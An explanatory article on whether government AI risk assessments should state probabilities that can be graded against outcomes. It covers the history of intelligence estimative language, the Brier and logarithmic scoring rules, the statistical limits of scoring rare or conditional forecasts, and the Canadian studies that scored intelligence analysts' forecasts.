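# Should government AI risk assessments be scored against what happens?

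## Government AI risk assessments and what it means to score them

A government AI risk assessment is a public body's judgement about the dangers that AI systems pose now or may pose later. These assessments cover subjects such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control, and they are meant to inform decisions about law, spending and security. Many contain statements about the future, but few are worded so that a reader could check those statements later, and there appears to be no regular public record of their accuracy.

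In a scored assessment, a public body would state a probability, a deadline and a criterion for deciding whether its prediction came true, and someone would grade the prediction once the outcome was known. In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts began arguing about whether governments should do this, and the official vocabulary that some AI assessments now use comes from that argument.

### The bodies that write them

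AI safety institutes, cyber security agencies and intelligence bodies write about AI risk. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, whatever its official name. The British one, the AI Security Institute, dates from 2023 and is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff. It evaluates the risks AI poses to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and informs policymakers about current and emerging risks.

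Its American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, late October 2026) describes the latest change as recent. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its official duties voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign AI systems and the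 state of international competition, which is closer to intelligence work than to laboratory testing.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. On 24 November 2026 the centre did ask for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help that an AI model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. But the draft is guidance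 on testing rather than an assessment, and outsiders cannot score assessments that the centre does not publish.

Cyber security agencies assess what attackers will do with AI. In the UK, the assessment arm of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does this by combining classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. In May 2025 the NCSC published its main public judgement on the subject, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which uses the formal probability language of British intelligence.

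The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005 within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, is responsible for that language. The holder and a small team maintain professional standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government. Defence Intelligence, where some of these analysts work, has published regular assessments of the war in Ukraine using the same language.

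In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the standards for the intelligence agencies, including how analysts express probability. In July 2026 Jay Clayton, then the nominee for director, promised to limit the office to oversight and coordination (IANS, *Trump's DNI pick vows leaner spy office, stronger coordination*, 2026). Less than three months later, the president chose Clayton, by then the director, to also lead a new government AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

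### Test results, risk judgements and forecasts

Reports on AI risk mix statements of different kinds, and only some of them can be scored. Three invented sentences show the difference.

- A test result: "In our laboratory, Model X broke into 14 of 20 practice networks without human help."
- A risk judgement: "AI-assisted intrusion poses a serious danger to hospitals."
- A forecast: "There is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2027, the health ministry of a G7 country will state publicly that an attack run by an AI agent closed a hospital's emergency department."

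The test result describes what a model does today, and anyone with the same model and networks can repeat the test immediately. The risk judgement combines how likely an attack is, how bad it would be and how concerned a country should be. A year without attacks would not refute it, since a serious danger may not have led to an attack yet. Only the forecast specifies an event, a date, a source that will settle whether the event happened, and a number to compare with the outcome.

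Institutes sometimes make this distinction themselves. The British institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, stated that the report only described what systems could do in controlled tests and did not predict or assess real-world AI risks. The same release reported that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. A reader who extrapolates that rate into next year is making a forecast, but the institute did not make one, so nobody could mark it wrong if the rate changed.

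Some judgements about the present can also be scored. The claim "A hostile state is already using AI to find software flaws" is true or false today, though the analyst cannot tell which. If the analyst gives it a probability and the facts later come out, it can be scored in the same way as a forecast. But the facts may stay secret for decades.

### From "serious possibility" to official yardsticks

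Sherman Kent, a senior figure in the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had sorted intelligence writing in much the same way. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) imagined an officer briefing on aerial photographs. The officer first reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to plain fact. The officer then calls it "almost certainly" military, a judgement about something knowable but not known. Finally, the officer says the other side will "probably" lengthen the runway, though it may not yet have decided. Kent observed that the most important passages of intelligence reports consist mostly of the last two kinds of statement, so words like "probably" matter a great deal.

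Kent had learned this from an estimate the office issued in March 1951, NIE 29-51, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds "a serious possibility" meant. Kent replied that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who with his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording, and was surprised in turn. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

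Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the words used to express probability. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then realized that neither the evidence nor the English language could support such fine distinctions. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and defined five levels: "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible" for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds no one could estimate. They also ruled out adding modifiers to it, as in "serious possibility".

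Kent called the colleagues who objected "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians", and admitted that the label carried some disapproval. The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions give language a false precision. Kent regretfully conceded their point that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey printed alongside Kent's essay, partly supported both sides. It found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

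Kent also observed that analysts faced with a difficult estimate use expressions such as "it appears", "reports suggest" and "a distinct possibility" because these seem to convey a definite meaning while relieving the writer of responsibility for it. Kent wanted analysts to commit to their estimates, and wrote, "Let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours." The proposal was about communication, and Kent did not ask anyone to keep a tally, but estimates worded so evasively also cannot be scored.

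The campaign failed in its own time, as a later introduction to Kent's essay acknowledges. It revived only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. The National Intelligence University recounts that Congress then passed a law in 2004 requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007. The present version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments, lets analysts choose between two sets of terms tied to the same percentages. The British equivalent is the probability yardstick, most recently set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

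| US Directive 203: terms | US range | UK yardstick: term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
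| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales are similar but do not quite match. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and most people would take those to mean different things. Adjacent American bands share an endpoint, so 20% belongs to two of them, while the British bands have gaps between them, so some figures, such as 37%, belong to none. "Realistic possibility" is also the sort of phrase that Kent tried to ban, although the British scale defines it numerically.

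Both governments distinguish likelihood from confidence, which is how sound the evidence for a judgement is. Both also prefer words to numbers in finished reports. The UK government says a figure such as 55% would look too precise, because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data.

Analysts may not always use the official scales. PHIA's common standards allow other probabilistic wording if the analyst explains it. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The writer thinks seven bands are too many and would prefer four. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that having an official scale does not guarantee assessments that can be scored.

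The directive treats accuracy as a standard. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong, and to be clear about likelihood and timing so that others can assess accuracy later. The directive requires every agency to review its reports against the standards, but it does not require anyone to record whether the events they predicted happened. This is process accountability, in which analysts answer for how they reached a judgement, rather than outcome accountability, in which they would answer for whether it proved accurate.

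### How a score works

The usual way to score forecasts against outcomes is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect record scores 0, and the worst possible record scores 1.

No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, so the outcome was 0. The member of Kent's board who had meant 80% would have scored 0.80 squared, or 0.64. Kent, at 65%, would have scored 0.42, and the member at 20% would have scored 0.04. The sentence they all approved can't be scored because it gave no number.

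Official terms reduce the problem but do not remove it. If an American analyst writes "unlikely" and the event does not happen, a reader who takes the word to mean 20% would score the forecast 0.04, while one who takes it to mean 45% would score it 0.20. The grader must pick a figure, often the middle of the band, and the analyst may not have had that figure in mind.

We can learn more from a record of several forecasts than from a single forecast. Suppose two institutes each give probabilities for the same four events, and the first two happen.

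| Event | Outcome | Institute A | A's squared error | Institute B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | happened | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | happened | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | did not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.10 | | 0.25 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. Institute B's calibration is perfect, because it gave four events a 50% chance each and exactly two happened. But B's forecasts are useless, because they give a minister no idea which events to prepare for. B lacks discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that do not. Institute A has this ability, since it gave higher probabilities to the two events that happened than to the two that did not. A's calibration is harder to judge. Both of the events it thought more likely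 than not happened, which hints that A was too cautious, but two events are too few to tell. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so A scores better.

### The question in dispute

Supporters of having AI risk assessors publish probabilities for others to grade in this way argue that accuracy cannot improve unless it is measured. An agency that never compares its judgements with events cannot find out which of its methods or analysts to trust. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, wrote in Policy Options in 2014 that intelligence organisations hardly ever make this comparison, partly because it takes so much time, and presented outcome accountability as a practical option for them. Some critics object that the judgements are too vague or too hedged with conditions to grade; the former analyst in The Cipher Brief maintains that what analysts get right or wrong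 is "not so binary". Others argue that politicians and managers will use scores to assign blame, which would push analysts back towards the evasive wording that Kent complained of. Some doubt that numbers help decisions at all, since a minister may act no differently on 30% than on "unlikely". Critics also worry that a public forecast of an AI-enabled attack might alarm people or show an attacker where a government expects to be weak. If the forecast prompts a good defence, the attack may never come, making the forecast look wrong even though it was useful.

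## What a score can and cannot show

Scoring is useful only if analysts get their best results by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Some simple schemes encourage exaggeration instead. Suppose an agency gives an analyst one point for each percentage point of probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. An analyst who thinks an attack has an 80% chance can expect 68 points from saying 80% and 80 points from saying 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject linear scores of this kind despite their "intuitive appeal". They require a "strictly proper" rule, under which forecasters can expect their best score only by stating their real belief.

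### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that analysts expect their best (lowest) score only when they report the probability they believe. For events that happen 80% of the time, an analyst who says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, for an average of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. An analyst who says 80% averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the first analyst's overstatement of 0.1.

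The same holds for any probability. If the true chance is *p* and the analyst states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The analyst cannot change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. It grows slowly, so an analyst who is off by ten percentage points loses very little on each forecast, and a grader needs many forecasts to detect the error.

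The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the analyst gave to what happened, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better. It is also strictly proper. In the example above, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.50, while saying 90% gives 0.54. The two rules differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If one analyst gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. An analyst who said 0% would receive an infinite penalty, which no later forecast could offset. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, because each measure weighs errors differently.

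Comparing published Brier scores also requires checking the scale. Some tournament papers, including *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.50 on the 0-to-2 scale, so a score of 0.30 is worse than guessing on the first scale and much better on the second.

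### Separating skill from easy questions

An average Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the nature of the questions, but statisticians can split it into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports a Brier score of 0.074 for 1,514 forecasts by an intelligence unit, where 0 is perfect. That score is the variance of the outcomes (0.240), minus how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't (0.182), plus the error from stated probabilities not matching how often events happened (0.016).

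The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened. It is the share that happened multiplied by the share that did not, with a maximum of 0.25 when the two are equal. Someone who knew the overall frequency and gave it as every forecast would have a score equal to this term, which is 0.240 on these questions. For the discrimination term, the grader groups forecasts by stated probability and measures how far the frequency of events in each group lies from the overall frequency. The analysts' 0.182 means they removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the frequency observed there. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

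The split needs several forecasts at each probability. In the example of two institutes and four events, Institute A used four different probabilities once each. The formula would give it perfect discrimination whatever four different probabilities it used, because the observed frequency in a group of one forecast is always either 0% or 100%.

The uncertainty term is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. If half the questions ask whether the sun will rise and the other half ask whether it will fail to rise, half the answers are yes, so the term is at its maximum even though anyone could answer every question. The term does help explain why headline scores from different subjects are not comparable. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate scores 0.25 on events that happen half the time and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. A cyber agency that averages 0.05 on rare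 attacks could therefore be less skilled than an economics ministry that averages 0.20 on recessions.

### How many forecasts are enough

A single outcome proves almost nothing about whether an assessment was right. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) points out that if an event given a 90% chance does not occur, no one can conclude that the assessment was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. One case can refute an assessment only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%.

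Suppose an agency says 90% about events that happen 80% of the time. In 20 forecasts, an average of 16 events would happen, compared with 18 if the agency were well calibrated. But chance typically moves the observed frequency by about 7 percentage points over 20 forecasts (the standard error), which is most of the 10-point gap. Over 100 forecasts, the standard error falls to about 3 points. A grader might call an agency overconfident only if a well-calibrated agency would have less than a 5% chance of at least as many misses. The grader would then catch this overconfident agency 37% of the time with 20 forecasts and 87% of the time with 100.

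Practical experience also supports the arithmetic. The Good Judgment Project was the tournament that identified the first "superforecasters" by their exceptional accuracy. A former participant writes in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes roughly 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones.

An AI safety institute that published ten forecasts a year at around 90% would need a decade to reach 100, and by then its staff, methods and the technology would all have changed. The calculation also assumes that each forecast is independent. If 30 forecasts all depend on how quickly AI agents improve, one mistake about that could make all 30 wrong, so they would provide much less evidence than 30 unrelated ones. An institute could build a useful record faster with many short-term questions on varied subjects than with a few large ones.

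### Why quiet years say little about catastrophes

The events that worry governments most are the hardest to score, because they may never happen even if the risk is serious. Suppose one institute puts the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no event in 10 years | Chance of no event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
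| 5% | 60% | 8% |

Ten years without a catastrophe have a 90% chance under the lower institute's figure and a 60% chance under the higher one, so they favour the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1. A minister who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should end the decade about 60% confident in the lower one. It would take 56 years without a catastrophe to favour it by 10 to 1. A catastrophe in any one year would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, but the purpose of the assessment is to help avoid one.

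Someone who always predicts that nothing will happen can get a good Brier score without any skill when most of the events are unlikely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

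Averaging scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate and 50 about events as uncertain as a coin toss. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and scores about 0.125. Another knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin tosses, and scores about 0.10. The second looks better because lower scores are better, but a government worried about catastrophe would much prefer the first. Graders can avoid this problem by reporting rare events separately, but they still have to wait for enough of them to occur.

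### Ranges instead of single numbers

Official yardsticks express probability in bands, and an analyst may be unable to say more than "between 20% and 45%". No simple way of scoring such a range works. If the grader uses the midpoint, an analyst who says 20–45% gets the same score as one who says 32–33%, so neither has a reason to report the width honestly. If the grader uses whichever end of the range scores better, analysts get the best score by saying 0–100%. If the grader uses the worse end, they do best by shrinking the range to a single number.

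Several theorems show that the problem is general. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace it to indecision. Each probability in the range implies a different expected score, and the analyst has no basis for choosing among them. The paper's solution is for the decision-maker who will use the forecast to disclose how they might settle the ambiguity, for example by averaging the range or planning for the worst case. To stop the analyst from tailoring the answer, the decision-maker reveals only the odds of using each method, and the scorer then picks one at random. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty is the analyst's best strategy with this method of scoring. But it needs a minister who will describe their attitude to ambiguity in advance, and a public report has thousands of readers with different attitudes.

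A more practical remedy is for the institute to publish one number, which can be scored, and a range beside it showing how firm the evidence is. Nobody can check, though, whether that range was as wide as the evidence warranted. Ranges for quantities, such as "between 40 and 90 hospital attacks next year", are easier to score. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper "interval score" that accounts for both the width of the range and whether it contained the outcome.

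### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Ministers often want to know what will happen if they act. An institute might say that the chance of a major AI-enabled attack in 2028 is 10% if parliament requires licences for the most capable models and 20% if it does not. Once parliament has decided, graders can score only the forecast for the option it chose.

Readers can also easily mistake the pair for a claim that licensing would halve the risk. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were most likely to impose mandates where many people were dying, so a forecaster who firmly believed that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, parliament might be most likely to license AI models after a frightening incident, when the danger was already high.

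Karger and colleagues address this by asking forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes, and then comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast. The difference can be read as the policy's estimated effect, but no outcome can confirm it, since nobody can observe the same year both with and without the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard on which AI models estimate catastrophic risks, has a similar limit because it includes forecasts for both faster and slower AI progress than expected, and only one of those scenarios can occur.

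### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can look wrong because people acted on it and prevented what it predicted. Tetlock and Mellers write, for example, that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would not have happened if an intelligence agency had had information it could act on.

A scoring system could also reward the less useful warning. Suppose that a public warning of a 70% chance of an attack would lead hospitals to repair their systems thoroughly, cutting the chance to 10%, while a warning of 30% would lead to partial repairs and leave the chance at 30%. The milder warning is perfectly calibrated and has the better expected Brier score (0.21 against 0.45, where lower is better), even though the stronger warning prevents more attacks. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, make the same point about Ebola, where the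 forecast that minimises deaths may not be the most accurate one.

The best remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the response, such as "70% if fewer than half of hospitals install the update by March, 10% if more than half do." The institute can then give a strong warning without damaging its record when people act on it. But if most hospitals install the update, graders can score only the 10%, and the 70% remains untested. Hospitals may also respond in ways the institute did not specify, such as disconnecting their networks.

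### Choosing easy questions

An institute that picks its own questions can improve its average score without improving its judgement. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) should expect a better average from skipping every question whose true probability lies between *p* and 1 − *p*, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. An institute with an average of 0.16, for example, should expect to worsen it by answering questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%, which are often the ones on which a minister most needs advice.

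One response is to adjust scores for question difficulty. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of other people's median forecast on the same question. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, used a Brier score adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty as its official measure until March 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026).

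However, comparing forecasters with a crowd creates new incentives to game the score. If the grader averages the differences between a forecaster's scores and the crowd's, forecasters benefit from skipping questions on which the crowd is nearly right. Someone who knows that an event will not happen, when the crowd gives it 5%, can beat the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. If the grader adds up the differences instead, Sempere and Lawsen show that forecasters do best by answering every question and copying the crowd's average wherever they know nothing. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which measure performance against a reference forecast, are also generally improper, although with the Brier score forecasters gain almost nothing by misstating their probabilities once they have made many forecasts.

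It is better if forecasters don't choose the questions they are scored on. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, so an outside body could set a list of questions that every institute must answer. Someone must still make sure that the list includes the questions that matter, not just those that are easy to resolve. Where an assessment rests on secret evidence, there may be no other forecasters to compare it with.

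### Outcomes that are decades away

Some AI risks are so far off that assessments of them cannot be scored in time to be useful. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, so knowing who had a good short-range record did not help to show whether the long-range risk was high or low.

Another approach is to find early indicators, events in the next few years that should change a reasonable person's view of the distant outcome. Suppose a forecaster puts the long-run risk at 1% and gives an indicator a 10% chance of occurring. The forecaster would raise the estimate to 4% if the indicator occurs and lower it to about 0.7% if it does not. An indicator is more informative when it would move the estimate further and has a realistic chance of occurring.

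For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have done something as serious as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would shift their own view. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

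But the popular questions set a low standard. Even the best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, reached only 6.3% of the maximum possible information value, and most others fell far below that. The ratings also record how much eight people expected to change their minds. Nobody yet knows whether they will, or whether the indicators precede catastrophe.

Another method ignores the outcome and scores forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends this for subjects where feedback is slow and good indicators are scarce. In the version that Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, skilled forecasters work in separate groups, and each earns more the closer they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question seriously, the best way to match them is to try to answer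 it accurately.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. Those who competed to match a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as those who competed on Brier scores, and both groups did better than people who were told that accuracy would not count. On a second measure, which used the whole spread of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. These results are encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to be right about events only weeks away, a check that a panel asked about 2100 would not have.

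The method also rewards forecasters for ignoring information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other side will probably find the same information. That would not help an AI safety institute whose evidence came from confidential tests of an unreleased model.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of proven forecasters in the summer of 2020 how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 were closely correlated (0.83). Later research supported some of the rankings, including the low rankings of contact tracing and bans on large gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. Their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000. The actual figure was just under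 379,000, near the upper end of the range they had thought fairly likely. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

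## Intelligence reports scored after the fact: the Canadian studies

The main case of a government assessment unit having its everyday forecasts scored comes from Canada. The Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes about foreign developments for senior officials and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Alan Barnes, who ran the secretariat's Middle East and Africa division, gave the analysts a list of terms with fixed numerical meanings and began tracking whether the events they forecast happened. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that he heard Barnes describe this at a meeting, pointed out that the division had already set up the conditions for a study of accuracy, and offered to do the statistics.

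### How the researchers built the record

Analysts in the division expressed probability in words and, in the internal version of each report, put a number beside them. "Very unlikely" went with 10% and "almost certain" with 90%. They could choose only nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. The numbers did not appear in the finished reports. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites observations by Barnes that Canadian analysts were reluctant to give readers numbers, found it hard to calculate a figure when the uncertainty came from gaps in knowledge, and worried that figures would mislead.

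For the 2014 study, Mandel and Barnes reviewed reports that 15 analysts had written between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts had already sorted their judgements into plain forecasts, conditional forecasts ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and explanations of past or current events, and their managers had the final say. The researchers counted judgements repeated within a report only once, then narrowed the set in several steps.

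| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgements | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by single analysts with complete records | 1,514 |

The final set therefore contains about 65% of the unconditional forecasts and none of the conditional ones, which made up 15% of all judgements. Ministers choosing between policies often need conditional forecasts.

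Two subject experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. Where a forecast gave no deadline, the researchers inferred one from the period the report covered. The experts judged separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. They could not give a clear yes or no for about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers, usually because the wording was loose and the evidence was mixed.

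### How accurate the analysts were

The division's Brier score of 0.074 reflected a strong ability to distinguish events that would happen from events that would not. If we read every forecast above 50% as a "yes" and the rest as a "no", the analysts were right 94% of the time. Mandel and Barnes also compared pairs made up of one event that happened and one that did not. The analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened in about 94% of these pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they did not get this record by hedging.

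On the same measure, senior analysts scored 95% and junior analysts 91%. "Senior" generally meant more than four years in the secretariat, and the seven senior analysts wrote 68% of the forecasts. Analysts scored 97% on questions that experts rated easier and 91% on those rated harder. Discrimination did not differ detectably between more and less important questions, or between forecasts for the next six months and longer ones.

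Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014) reached similar conclusions in a government technical report from four months earlier, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They scored 1,422 forecasts, some of them from interdepartmental committee reports. The two sets of forecasts probably overlap, so the report is only weak independent confirmation.

### Underconfidence and how to correct it

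The analysts' main error was underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were too close to 50%. Suppose an analyst gives 20 events a 75% chance each, and 18 of them happen. The analyst has picked out likely events well, but has led the minister to expect that five of them wouldn't happen, when only two didn't. A minister who acts only on risks above 80% would have ignored all 20 warnings.

Underconfidence was worse on harder questions (a median gap of about 11 percentage points, against 4 on easier ones) and on questions that mattered more to policymakers (7 points against 4). The first result is surprising because people usually become overconfident when questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they must defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* adds that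 analysts' training warns them about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. These explanations are plausible, but the study had no comparison group of analysts without such pressures. The scale may also have contributed, because an analyst who believed something was 97% likely had to choose between 90% and 100%.

An agency that knows its analysts are underconfident can move their probabilities away from 50% before it publishes them. If *f* is the analyst's probability, the formula that Mandel and Barnes used is

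*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*),

where *t* is the corrected probability and any *a* above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. For these forecasts the best value of *a* was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. Since 92% was not on the division's scale, the researchers moved each result to the nearest value that was.

| Analyst's probability | Relabelled as |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% |
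| 25% | 10% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

Relabelling reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Based on the formula that splits a Brier score into its components, this would improve the average score from 0.074 to about 0.06 without any new information about the Middle East.

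However, the researchers chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so it would probably improve new forecasts less. The table also turns "almost certain" into complete certainty, so a single miss would give the division an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the correction before studying their own records. They also point out that regular readers may already have learned to treat a cautious source's forecasts as stronger than they sound, and would then adjust forecasts that had already been corrected.

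### Forecasts too vague to score

The later study was larger and exposed a bigger problem with vague forecasts. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and tried to translate verbal terms such as "likely" into numbers. They could not do this for 1,609 of them, or 44%, which they attribute to imprecise language. In the 2014 study, the forecasts without numbers had used words such as "could" and "might". "The militia could attack the capital" is as compatible with a 5% chance as with a 60% chance, so a grader cannot fairly assign it a figure. Graders can instead ask other analysts to estimate the probability such sentences imply, as described in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), which compares American reports with a prediction market. But the resulting score depends partly on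 those analysts' guesses.

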